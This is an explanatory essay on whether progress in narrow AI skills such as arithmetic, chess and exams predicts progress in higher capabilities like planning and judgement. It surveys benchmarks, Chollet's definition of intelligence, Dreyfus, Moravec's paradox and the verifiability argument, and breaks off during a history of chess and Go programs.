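# Whether gains in narrow computational skill predict progress on higher cognitive capabilities

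## The question, and how narrow skill is distinguished from higher cognition

Computers have always been faster than people at arithmetic. In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In the 2020s language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to answer questions and follow instructions, began to pass professional exams. After each success, some people expected computers to get better at planning, judgement, learning from experience and understanding others, while others thought the machine had only become good at one thing.

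The disagreement starts from a difference in how machines and people acquire skills. A pocket calculator multiplies long numbers without error because an engineer built multiplication into it, and nobody infers that it has broader abilities. A seven-year-old who multiplies quickly and correctly gives a teacher some reason to expect good work in other subjects, because the child learned multiplication using attention, memory and reasoning that are also used in those subjects. A modern AI model is harder to classify because it learned arithmetic, as the child did, but from far more text than any child reads and by a different process.

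Narrow computational skill is ability at a well-specified task with checkable answers, such as arithmetic, a board game or a written exam. Higher cognitive capabilities, such as planning, judgement and understanding people, apply across many loosely specified tasks. Whether progress in narrow skill predicts progress in higher capabilities depends on what "predict" means and where one draws the line between the two.

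### Three meanings of "predict"

Suppose researchers give fifty models an algebra test and a planning test. If the models that do well at algebra also tend to do well at planning, the scores correlate, and a model's algebra score helps predict its planning score. This kind of evidence requires many models that have taken both tests, and it doesn't show what causes the correlation. For example, a company that spends more on training may get a model that is better at both, even if neither ability contributes to the other.

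Transfer is a gain on one task caused by training on another, and showing it takes an experiment. Researchers train one copy of a model on algebra, give another copy the same amount of training on something else, and compare their planning. Because the copies started out identical, a difference in planning is probably due to the algebra training. The result is strong evidence about the model and training tested, but weaker evidence about others. Transfer between similar tasks, such as algebra and geometry, is called near transfer. The dispute over higher cognition is mostly about far transfer, which is between dissimilar tasks.

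Algebra would be a leading indicator for planning if gains in algebra regularly came before gains in planning. To show this, researchers need dated scores over several years and, better still, forecasts written down before the results came in. The order of gains is not enough, because when all scores are rising, one will always have risen earlier. By a stricter test, algebra is a useful leading indicator if forecasts of planning scores a set number of months ahead are more accurate when they use the current algebra score as well as past planning scores than when they use past planning scores alone.

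Two abilities can be correlated, or one can be a leading indicator of the other, even if practising one does not improve the other. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) compares intelligence with physical fitness. If many people were tested at sprinting, swimming, sit-ups and basketball throws, all the results would correlate. Yet a month of practice at basketball throws would do little for anyone's swimming. In computing, arithmetic speed was a leading indicator without transfer. It rose for decades before any computer could hold a conversation, and today's language models depend on it, but no machine learned to converse by practising arithmetic.

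### How models learn and how testers score them

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it imitates worked examples. In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, it tries tasks and receives a reward when an automatic check accepts its result. This last method suits narrow skills well because a program can check a sum or the outcome of a game far more easily than it can check a piece of advice.

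Testers compare models on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, writes the usual score as a weighted average:

Φ(π, M, p) = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)], summed over all tasks μ in M.

Here π is the system, M is the set of tasks, p(μ) is the weight of task μ, and R(π, μ) is the system's result on that task. E is the expected value, which matters because many systems answer differently on different tries. Hernández-Orallo also gives a worst-case score, the lowest expected result on any task in the set. Two models with the same average can have very different worst-case scores, and a user who depends on the task a model does worst on will care more about that score than the average.

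A benchmark can be poor evidence of ability for three reasons. It may be saturated, meaning that the best models all score near its ceiling and it no longer separates them. It may be contaminated, meaning that a model's training data included test questions or close copies of them, which raises the score without raising the ability. Or it may have low construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the ability people take it to measure. For example, a planning test has low construct validity if a model can pass it by recalling published travel itineraries.

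### Four places to draw the line

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, the economists Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) asked why American industries that adopted computers also came to employ more college graduates. Their answer depends on dividing tasks into routine ones, which a machine can do by following explicit programmed rules, and nonroutine ones, whose rules nobody understands well enough to write as code. They take the idea from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed that people know more than they can tell. For example, studying the theory of cars can't replace a driver's skill. Their routine tasks include calculation and record-keeping, and their nonroutine tasks include medical diagnosis, legal writing, persuading and managing.

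Chess is not in the list, but Deep Blue won by following explicit rules for searching through moves, so chess was routine by this definition by 1997 at the latest. A medical exam was not routine in 2003, because it requires diagnosis and no program could then read the questions well enough to attempt it.

The division between routine and nonroutine tasks described its period well. Labour spent on routine tasks in the United States declined from the 1970s while nonroutine analytic and interactive work grew, and the model can explain 60 per cent of the estimated shift in demand towards college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998. Computing power had become enormously cheaper by then, but very few programs could solve a novel problem or make a persuasive argument. The division depends on the state of programming, however, as Autor and colleagues acknowledged. They classed driving through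 city traffic and reading the handwriting on a cheque as nonroutine because nobody could "at present" reduce them to rules. Machines have since learned to do both from examples, without a programmer writing out the rules. Under a literal reading of the definition, city driving is therefore still nonroutine even though machines do it, so the definition no longer separates what machines can do from what they can't.

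Psychologists arrived at a different division by way of people's test scores. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, the product of more than a century of factor analysis (a statistical method that groups tests on which scores rise and fall together), has three levels. Many narrow abilities at the bottom belong to a smaller number of broad abilities, and at the top stands a general factor, a single statistical dimension that summarises what all the scores share without showing what causes it. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, use this model to say what artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would be: an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in versatility and proficiency. They choose ten broad abilities, give each a weight of 10 per cent, and break each into narrower abilities with sample questions. In October 2025 they published this profile of two OpenAI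 models:

| Broad ability (maximum 10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
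| Total (out of 100) | 27 | 57 |

In this scheme, "narrow" describes an ability's place in a hierarchy. Arithmetic is a narrow ability under mathematics, worth 2 of the 100 points, and the speed of doing simple sums is also listed under speed. Planning and theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, are narrow abilities under on-the-spot reasoning, though both are higher capabilities in the sense defined above. Chess has no entry, and neither does a medical exam, because Hendrycks and colleagues leave out specialised know-how and test what well-educated people can commonly do, although some of the exam's biology would come under general knowledge.

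From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the mathematics score rose by 6 points and on-the-spot reasoning by 7, while long-term memory storage, the ability to keep what one has newly learned, stayed at zero. These scores are weak evidence for either side of the dispute, since two models are too few for a correlation and they differ in far more than their mathematical training. The scores also depend on judgement, because graders apply the task descriptions by hand, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect different people to arrive at different totals. Newer models have since replaced both GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) recommends retesting every finding of inability on each new model, which includes the zero for memory.

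A model can also perform a task well without having the ability the task seems to require. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for cases where a model's strength in one area covers for a weakness in another. For example, a model that cannot store new memories can still work on a large software project if its users paste all the code into its context window, the text it can take in at one time. The model then appears to remember the project, but this workaround fails when the work requires weeks of accumulated experience.

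*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) lists ten faculties, drawing on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions (which direct behaviour towards goals). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

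Burnell and colleagues do not put computation in a separate, lower category. They count arithmetic as mathematical reasoning, which they group with deduction and analogy. Medical knowledge comes under memory, and diagnostic exam questions would also draw on abductive reasoning, the search for the most likely explanation of a set of observations. Chess draws on planning, an executive function that they describe broadly as building up and pruning a decision tree. Deep Blue, the 1997 chess computer, searched a tree of possible moves, so a tester who used chess alone would have to credit it with a higher-order ability that it showed nowhere else. To guard against this, their protocol requires several tasks for each faculty, in different formats, with questions that stay private. A representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education does the same tasks, and a system's score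 on each faculty is the percentage of those adults it outperforms.

The protocol has not yet produced results on this question. The paper's profiles describe imaginary systems, and Burnell and colleagues report large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, the higher capabilities whose progress one would want to predict. They want to test a system as a whole, including its built-in tools, and they concede that this resembles concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. If a model passes its sums to a calculator program, its perfect arithmetic score is no more informative about its reasoning than the calculator's own score would be. At a minimum, they require that the people in the comparison get the same tools.

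Chollet, who wrote his paper while at Google, instead separates skill at any task from the efficiency with which a system acquires skill, and counts only the efficiency as intelligence. This efficiency depends on how much skill a system gains over a range of tasks, relative to the knowledge it started with (its priors) and the practice it has had (its experience), with more credit when new situations differ more from old ones. By this standard, arithmetic, chess, the medical exam and any other single task, however hard, test only skill. An exam result would be evidence about a model's intelligence only if we also knew how many medical texts and practice questions had gone into its training.

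He describes a scale of generalisation rather than a single boundary. A sorting program proved correct does not generalise, because it encounters nothing new. Local generalisation handles new cases of a known task, as when an image classifier recognises a cat it has not seen before. Broad generalisation covers a whole domain, and his example is a robot that can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Extreme generalisation extends to entirely new tasks. He matches the scale to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll levels, with task-specific skill at the bottom and the general factor at the top. He also insists that test tasks be new to the developers as well as to the system, since a programmer who knows the puzzle can solve it and write the solution into the program.

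Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, think the search for an ability behind the performances is a mistake. They would measure only generality, which they first define as the average performance of a model M over an environment of tasks Q:

E_G(M) = E[f_M(t)], with t drawn from Q,

where f_M(t) is the model's performance on task t, between 0 and 1. As evidence they set models' results on ARC, a puzzle test that Chollet designed to fit his definition, beside results on LMArena, a benchmark of human preference. The models that do better on ARC are not always the ones people prefer. That is a reason not to use ARC as a stand-in for usefulness. It bears less on Chollet's distinction, because people may prefer an answer for reasons unrelated to how efficiently the model learns. And somebody still has to choose Q. If Q consists mostly of exam questions, a good examinee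 will look general.

The choice among these schemes changes what counts as evidence. If a model failed a medical exam last year and passes it this year, the economists' division already counts this as progress in nonroutine work, which is the outcome to be predicted. For Chollet, it is one more skill, and what it predicts remains an open question. Burnell and colleagues would ask how much of the gain came from memory and how much from reasoning. A definition based on the form of the task treats well-specified tasks with checkable answers as narrow, so it classifies the exam as narrow skill and patient care as higher cognition. Its advantage is that the classification does not change as machines improve.

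### Jagged capabilities

A system has jagged capabilities if it is far above people on some tasks and below them on others that people find no harder. The term comes from a 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, published in *Organization Science* in March 2026 (Harvard Business School, 2026). Among 758 management consultants, those who used a language model did much better than the others on tasks within its abilities, but worse on a task of similar difficulty that was beyond it. The researchers called the boundary between such tasks a "jagged technological frontier".

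*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes the unevenness of AI performance as local, because a small change in the wording or format of a request can turn success into failure, and opaque, because the user can hardly tell in advance when this will happen. A good average score is therefore a poor predictor of success on the next task. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) presumes, but does not show, that the pattern comes from abilities that models lack, including metacognition, cognitive flexibility and common sense. It also argues, more convincingly, that people's sense of which abilities go together comes from knowing other people, and so misleads them about systems that reach their results by other means.

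Narrow skill could still predict higher cognition even if models are jagged, because jaggedness describes how a system compares with people, whereas a correlation across models depends on how the models compare with one another. GPT-5 equalled or beat GPT-4 on all ten abilities in the table above, but its profile was still very uneven by human standards. A series of models could rank in the same order on every test, making the correlations between tests very high, even if each model remained worse than a child at something.

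### The AI effect

The AI effect is the habit of reclassifying a task as routine after a machine has done it. In 2003, a program that diagnosed illnesses from a patient's own description would have counted as doing nonroutine work. Once such programs exist, people may say that diagnosis was routine all along. In her history of early AI research, Pamela McCorduck wrote that whenever someone got a computer to play good draughts or solve simple informal problems, critics replied that this was not thinking.

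Krašovec (2025), in *The AI effect today*, objects mainly that people deny a task requires intelligence only after a machine has performed it, so their standard seems to be whatever machines cannot yet do. His explanation is psychological. People experience their own intelligence as self-awareness, so calling a machine intelligent feels to them like calling it aware. Since they are sure it is not aware, they deny that it is intelligent. His main example is how critics have belittled AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat leading players at the board game Go.

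Chollet takes the critics' side. Nobody is born knowing chess, so it is reasonable to infer that a person who plays it well used a general ability to learn it. The inference fails for a program that became good at chess in some other way. Chollet attributes any intelligence involved to the researchers who wrote the program. Hernández-Orallo similarly writes that the team behind Deep Blue, with the help of a powerful computer, could be said to have defeated Kasparov in 1997.

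Chollet explains why the critics may have been right to withdraw the label, but he does not answer the complaint about timing, because no system can meet or fail a standard that is set only after the event. Krašovec's own definition of intelligence is too broad. He defines it as the ability to make autonomous decisions that suit the environment, and he counts a network's training data as its environment, so almost any trained network would qualify.

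Writing down an expectation in advance avoids the quarrel. In 1973 Allen Newell, a psychologist and pioneer of computer science, listed what studies of human players had shown chess to involve, including planning, evaluation, and several kinds of learning. According to Chollet, the assumption was that a machine would need these general abilities to master the game. Deep Blue mastered it without them, and neither the program nor the knowledge gained in building it carried over to anything but similar board games. Because Newell had named the abilities beforehand, Deep Blue's success could count as evidence against the assumption.

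Without such a list, both sides can avoid being proved wrong. A sceptic can deny that narrow gains ever lead to higher capabilities by calling each achievement narrow once a machine has managed it, while an enthusiast can claim that they always do by calling each new exam result a higher capability. A testable claim has to name the narrow test, the higher tasks, the scoring method and a date. Developers must also not train directly on the higher tasks, or a gain there would reflect practice. Since naming a task helps developers prepare for it, forecasters can publish the kind of task and the scoring rule but keep the individual cases secret. For instance, a forecaster might state that models scoring above 90 per cent on a certain algebra test will within a year be able to organise a two-week trip for a group whose wishes keep changing, to the satisfaction of independent judges who alone have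 seen the cases.

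## Theoretical arguments that one does or does not imply the other

In 1958, long before his 1973 list, Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who together wrote one of the first chess programs, held that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual work. Some AI researchers now make a similar case for mathematics. Critics have given several arguments that success at well-specified tasks reveals little about anything else. A newer argument concerns which skills are easy to train.

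### From chess to mathematics

The chess argument needs three premises:

1. People use planning, evaluation and learning to play chess well.
2. A task requires the same abilities of whoever or whatever performs it.
3. The abilities that chess requires are also the core of other intellectual work.

Callum Hackett argues in *The biggest mistake in AI research* that people infer the core of intelligence from good chess play because they wrongly assume that the task alone determines how complex a player's behaviour must be, regardless of the player. If a programmer stores the board as an array of numbers, the machine doesn't need to see it. A fast machine can also examine positions that a person would have to rule out by judgement.

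According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", wrote that this is possible in chess because programs can rely on the limited effective branching of the move tree, meaning that only a few continuations at each turn need a closer look. Looking d turns ahead with b continuations per turn means examining b^d lines of play, or 59,049 lines for three continuations and ten turns. Someone planning a trip with a thousand options at each of ten stages would face 10^30 plans, too many for any computer to go through.

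A narrow test is good evidence of a higher capability only if having that capability is the easiest way to pass the test. Chess did not meet this condition, because search was easier for a machine than general abilities, so even a weaker version of the argument fails. Claude Shannon wrote in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* that solving the problem would force people either to admit that mechanised thinking is possible or to restrict their concept of thinking. People can also keep their concept of thinking and conclude that chess does not require it.

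Gains in mathematics may predict wider progress. In a podcast summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*, Sébastien Bubeck and Ernest Ryu of OpenAI argued in 2026 that a proof demands consistent reasoning over hours, days or even years, and that a single mistake invalidates it. A system that produces long proofs must therefore be able to find and fix its own errors. Bubeck expects progress in other sciences to follow, because they need the same ability and OpenAI's training methods are not specific to mathematics. He compares this with school, where students learn mathematics because it makes them think logically, though few will write proofs at work.

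Simple arithmetic supports the inference that a system able to write long, correct proofs can correct its own mistakes. If each step is right with probability p, and errors are independent, a chain of n steps is right with probability p^n. At 99 per cent per step, a 200-step proof is right only 13 per cent of the time. If the system also catches and repairs nine errors in ten, that rises to 82 per cent. Mathematics has another advantage over chess as evidence, because the language model that writes the proof also gives advice and plans trips, whereas Deep Blue only played chess.

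The argument that mathematical skill carries over to other fields is weaker. A mathematician can find an error by reading the proof, because everything needed to judge each step is on the page or in the rules. In biology, the error may be a false belief about a cell, which rereading will not expose. Mathematical training might therefore improve a model's logic in every field without improving its judgement about facts and people. Using a general training method does not solve this problem, because a method that works in many fields can still produce systems that each work in only one. In the 2010s, reinforcement learning produced strong players of Atari games, Go and Dota 2, but nobody expected the system trained on Go to play Dota well.

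Ryu's own example also does not settle the self-correction premise. He used ChatGPT to solve a 42-year-old problem in optimisation theory in twelve hours over three evenings, after more than 40 fruitless hours without it. But The Decoder reports that Ryu acted as the verifier, catching errors and steering the conversation, so he did at least part of the error correction himself. The comparison with school depends on whether mathematics teaches people to think better about other things, which psychologists have studied directly.

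### The first-step fallacy

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the idea that intelligent activities lie on one continuum and differ only in complexity, which would make any improvement in a program a step towards human intelligence. He later called this the first-step fallacy, a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

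Researchers tend to solve the easy parts of a task first, so extrapolating from their early progress overestimates their later progress, even if they are on the right path. Bar-Hillel saw this happen in machine translation. In the first year, researchers solved many problems quickly and came to believe that a working system was close, but these were the simplest problems, and the few that remained were very hard.

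Dreyfus also had a reason to think they were on the wrong one. He divided intelligent activity into four areas:

- associative activity, such as learning nonsense syllables or translating word by word with a dictionary;
- simple formal activity, such as noughts and crosses or elementary logic, where a program can calculate everything it needs;
- complex formal activity, such as chess and Go, where the rules are exact but the possibilities are too many to list;
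- non-formal activity, such as using a natural language, solving riddles and handling the unstructured problems of daily life.

Dreyfus argued that programs succeed at simple formal tasks because every relevant fact is explicit. In non-formal activity, nobody can list the relevant facts beforehand. Someone betting on a horse usually looks at its age, jockey and past results, but the decisive fact may be that the horse is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has quarrelled with the owner. A program that checked every such possibility would never finish, and one that ignored them would sometimes miss what an intelligent person would notice. People keep these possibilities at the edge of attention without examining each one. Programs succeed at formal tasks because those tasks don't require this ability, so Dreyfus concluded that their success gives no reason to expect success in non-formal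 activity.

In 1963, the AI researchers Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman wrote that nobody had ever demonstrated an insurmountable hurdle on the way to human intelligence. Dreyfus replied by rewriting their passage as the work of a fifteenth-century alchemist, for whom nobody had demonstrated an insurmountable hurdle on the way to the philosopher's stone. The parody counters their inference, because the lack of a disproof is not evidence that a path exists. But it doesn't show that no path exists, and Dreyfus himself noted that people eventually made gold from lead, after they had moved from alchemy to chemistry and then to nuclear physics.

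Dreyfus's forecasts were much less successful than his criticism. He called non-formal activity, most strikingly natural language, "totally intractable" for digital computers, and thought they could handle chess and Go only to a small extent. Language models running on digital computers now converse fluently. Seymour Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, had already mocked Dreyfus for suggesting that a computer-controlled arm could hardly move fast enough to play ping-pong. Dreyfus did allow for a different kind of computer, quoting Shannon's suggestion that tasks such as translation might need one whose individual components do not carry out simple, easily described functions. That description fits artificial neural networks fairly well, although engineers build them in software on ordinary digital machines.

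The logical point holds even though the forecasts failed. Success at a narrow task is evidence that a path leads further only if that success would have been less likely on a path that stops short. The monkey's climb halfway up the tree is not evidence that trees lead to the moon, because it could have climbed that far either way. Language models did not grow out of the chess programs of the 1950s, so a forecaster who had expected better chess to lead to conversation would have been right about the outcome for the wrong reason.

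### Moravec's paradox

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Melanie Mitchell (2021) quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that computers can fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but that it is difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. Marvin Minsky, another AI pioneer, summarized this as "easy things are hard".

Moravec attributed the paradox to evolution. The parts of the brain that handle sensing and moving evolved over about a billion years, while deliberate reasoning is a thin, recent addition. Perception feels effortless because most of the work is unconscious, so how hard a task feels is a poor guide to how much computation it takes. A machine that does something people find very hard may therefore still be unable to do something they find easy.

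This is a sound warning against one kind of inference. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, said in 2016 that AI could probably automate, then or soon, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second. Mitchell cites this as an example of the same mistake, since a second of unconscious thought may involve a great deal of processing.

Moravec's paradox is less convincing as a general law. Adding two small numbers is easy for both people and machines, and predicting next year's share prices is hard for both. The paradox highlights tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, but doesn't establish how common they are. Its evolutionary explanation also has the awkward implication that explicit planning might be expected to be easy for machines, since it is deliberate reasoning and presumably evolved recently. Moravec would probably answer that reasoning works in people only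 because much older knowledge of the physical world supports it. If so, a machine without that knowledge should plan well in formal problems but badly in physical settings such as a kitchen.

Mitchell takes this further by calling it a fallacy that intelligence is all in the brain. If thinking depends on having a body, gains in disembodied skills such as mathematics will stop short of general intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the reply that the physicist Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and his intelligence did not suffer. But Hawking had learned about the world with a working body before he lost the use of it, so his case shows only that a mind can keep working without movement, not that it could have developed without it. According to *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial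 Systems* (2021), the report of a workshop that Mitchell opened with a talk on these fallacies, it would be hasty to dismiss such human features as quirks, since any generally intelligent system may need them to some degree.

### Names, tests and mechanisms

Another fallacy on Mitchell's list is to trust the names people give to programs and tests. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that programmers named parts of their programs "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL" and then believed the names. He recommended calling the part "G0034" and seeing whether they could still convince anybody that it understood something. Mitchell applies the complaint to benchmarks. By 2021 the best programs had outscored people on tests with names such as the RACE Reading Comprehension Dataset, and headlines said that computers were getting better than humans at reading. She thinks the tests covered only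 a very limited version of reading, and that on many of them programs could find the right answers from statistical patterns in the questions.

McDermott's relabeling exercise also applies to prediction. If researchers rename an algebra test "Test 17" and a planning test "Test 18", nobody will feel that a gain on one must bring a gain on the other. Only data can show whether the gains are connected. Relabeling removes the names as a reason to believe that the tests measure algebra and planning, but it doesn't show that they fail to measure them.

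Mitchell's later work is more about method. Her essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a 2025 lecture at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, describes Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. An official inquiry in 1904 judged his abilities genuine, but in 1907 the psychologist Oscar Pfungst showed that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when Hans could not see the questioner's face. Hans had been responding to tiny, involuntary changes in the questioner's expression, so his correct answers would not have predicted how well he would do at algebra.

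Her own group looked for a similar difference in AI models. They gave people and several models, including OpenAI's o3, simple puzzles in which a rule turns one coloured grid into another, and asked for both the answer and the rule. When people produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 90 per cent of the time. When the models produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 70 per cent of the time, and otherwise gave a rule that was wrong or that fitted the examples in a way the designer had not intended. This is evidence that equal scores can come from different methods, though a model may not have used the rule it stated, and o3 is no longer among the strongest models.

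In the same essay Mitchell writes that benchmark performance rarely predicts what a model can do in the real world. The Clever Hans argument cannot support this empirical claim, because performance on a test may correlate with a model's usefulness even if the model passes by unhuman means. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) presents her view that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition. She has also said, in the Santa Fe Institute's *Looking at AGI through the lens of natural intelligence*, that cognitive scientists regard intelligence as much broader than solving tasks. If she is right, the sceptics also lack the measure of higher capabilities they would need to show that narrow skill fails to predict them.

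### Skill that developers can buy

Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Developers can produce skill at any fixed task with built-in knowledge or more training data, so he concludes that such skill does not demonstrate intelligence unless the task is itself to acquire new skills across a broad range. He points to Kaggle, a website that runs machine-learning competitions, where the winning models are often too specialised to use on the real problem behind the competition.

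Hackett accepts Chollet's diagnosis but argues that developers can also raise scores on Chollet's remedy, the ARC puzzle test, through synthetic training data or heavy spending. ARC asks a system to infer a new rule from a few examples. Its designers keep the test puzzles secret, but developers can still guess what they will look like. The winners of the 2024 contest scored 53.5 per cent after training a language model on large amounts of synthetic puzzles, and the 2025 winners used more and better synthetic data to score 24 per cent on a harder version. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 reached 87.5 per cent on the original version, at a price that Hackett puts at $456,000 for 100 puzzles.

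These results weaken the test more than they weaken the argument behind it. By Chollet's definition, a high score at that price shows less intelligence than the same score at a hundredth of the price, and the contest's leaderboard didn't count the cost. But the results suggest that once the format of any fixed test is known, doing well on it becomes another skill.

Chollet's argument also leaves room for prediction. A system could have a high score without intelligence, but it doesn't follow that this is usually the case. A score can be good evidence of intelligence without proving it, just as a wet pavement is usually a good sign of rain even though someone may have hosed it down. Exam scores will predict performance on new tasks if developers raise them mostly by making better learners, but not if they do so mostly by buying more practice questions.

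### The verifiability argument

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and a founding member of OpenAI, argues from which tasks are easy to train AI on, rather than from what we can infer about a system from its skills. According to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, he holds that the easier a task's result is to verify, the more readily AI can automate it. The economists classed tasks as routine or nonroutine by whether a programmer could specify the rules. Karpathy instead considers whether anyone can check the outcome, which explains how machines learned tasks whose rules nobody could write down.

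Helen Toner's 2025 essay *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* explains why developers train reasoning so heavily on mathematics and coding. The main reason is that a program can grade the model's attempts during reinforcement learning, so training is limited mainly by computing power. When people have to grade every attempt, the developer must pay them and wait for them, and harder problems need scarcer experts.

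Automatic checking also helps after training. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At 5 per cent per try, a hundred tries have a 99.4 per cent chance of producing at least one correct answer. A reliable checker lets the user find it, but a user without one has to judge which of the hundred answers are the five or so that are right.

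Toner distinguishes between a task being easy to check and having a definite answer. Whether a series of reactions will produce a certain chemical has a definite answer, but finding out takes a laboratory. A poem that must meet fixed constraints of form has no single right answer, but the constraints are easy to check, so writing one is better suited to this kind of training than predicting the reactions. Progress on an open-ended task can therefore come early if someone can automate the grading.

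Whether progress in checkable skills leads to broader ability then depends on Toner's two questions. The first is in which areas besides mathematics and coding developers can grade hard problems automatically. They might, for example, use one language model to judge another's work, although its judgments may not match what people care about. The second is how much improvement in the automatically graded areas carries over to other areas. Only this carryover would mean that gains in narrow skill produce gains elsewhere. If developers find a way to grade legal advice and models then improve at it, the improvement came from training on legal advice, not from gains in mathematics or coding.

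Toner saw some spillover already. Researchers had found that adding computer code to pretraining improved models on reasoning problems that involved no code, and models trained heavily on mathematics and code had learned to notice mistakes, backtrack and divide problems into parts. Other cases were ambiguous. OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports, was good at work far from mathematics, but OpenAI had also trained it on browsing tasks, and outsiders could not tell how much each kind of training contributed. Researchers also had no principled way to predict how well performance on one task would carry over to another. Toner guessed that developers would learn to grade work in some more fields automatically, and that the resulting models would need only small, handmade sets of examples, perhaps hundreds or thousands, to excel in many others.

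The verifiability argument explains why mathematics should improve before consulting or essay-writing, but the order would be the same if gains in mathematics did not spill over to those tasks. On this argument the gap may also grow, because pretraining on human text tends towards human-level performance, as Toner observes, while automatic checking allows a model to go far beyond it. A model's mathematics score could then keep rising long after its judgement had stopped improving.

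### What each argument predicts

Each argument leads one to expect some results and would be in trouble if others appeared.

| Argument | Expected result | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics trains general reasoning | Extra training on mathematics alone improves long tasks in unrelated fields | Gains appear only on tasks that resemble mathematics |
| First-step fallacy | Progress stalls where nobody can list the relevant facts, until a different method arrives | One method, given more data and computing power, carries on from formal to non-formal tasks |
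| Moravec's paradox | Models that pass hard exams still fail at perception, movement and everyday common sense | Tasks are about as hard for machines, relative to one another, as they are for people |
| Mitchell's criticism of tests | Scores drop when testers change questions in ways that would not trouble a person, and they predict real work poorly | Scores survive such changes and track real work |
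| Chollet's argument | A score predicts little about new tasks unless one knows how much data and built-in knowledge went into it | Scores predict performance on new tasks equally well however developers obtained them |
| Verifiability with little spillover | The gap between checkable and uncheckable tasks widens as developers scale up automatic grading | Uncheckable tasks keep pace without graders or examples of their own |

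High correlations between scores across models would do little to settle this disagreement. Bubeck and Ryu would expect them, but Chollet could too, since a company with more money can train its models to be better at every skill at once. A better way to distinguish the positions is to add only mathematical training and then test the model on work that no program can grade.

Toner's guess lies between full spillover and none. She expects a model trained extensively on checkable problems to need only a few examples in a new field. Researchers could test this by giving one of two copies of a model extra training in mathematics, then counting how many worked examples of, say, personnel decisions each copy needs before experienced managers rate its decisions as good. If the copy with extra mathematics needs far fewer, then mathematics has made it a more efficient learner in that field, a gain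 Chollet would count as intelligence. The two copies might score the same before they see any examples, so a test given only at that point would miss the effect.

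## The historical record: what followed when machines mastered games, arithmetic and mathematics

After a machine masters a task, the same system may turn out to be good at other tasks, or engineers may use its method to build new systems for other tasks. A narrow success can be an early sign of wider progress in both cases. If the system already has other abilities, people can find them as soon as they test for them. Building new systems takes as long as engineers need to adapt the method, and it works only for tasks that suit the method.

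The best-known milestones are too few to establish a rule, and people remember them because they made headlines. They are useful as evidence mainly because people recorded beforehand what they expected to follow. Some of those expectations were too high and others far too low.

### Chess and Go

Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3½ games to 2½ in May 1997. Its special-purpose chips examined about 200 million positions a second and scored them by features such as material, pawn structure and king safety, which IBM's engineers had worked out with the help of grandmasters. The 1958 hope that a successful chess machine would have reached the core of human intellectual work was not fulfilled, because a function that scores pawn structures has no use outside chess. IBM next challenged human champions in 2011, at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, with a new system, Watson, which searched for evidence in text.

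Deep Blue's approach did not even carry over to Go. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, and a Go player about 250. Looking four moves ahead means examining about 1.5 million lines of play in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. Nobody knew a quick way to score an unfinished Go position, either. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told The New York Times that a computer might need a hundred years to beat people at Go. In 1998 Martin Müller, a strong amateur, gave one of the best Go programs a 29-stone head start and still won.

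In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one. DeepMind had trained one neural network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning, first on human games and then on games the program played against itself. During play, the program searched mainly the lines that the networks rated highly. In 2017 AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without human games, using only the rules and self-play.

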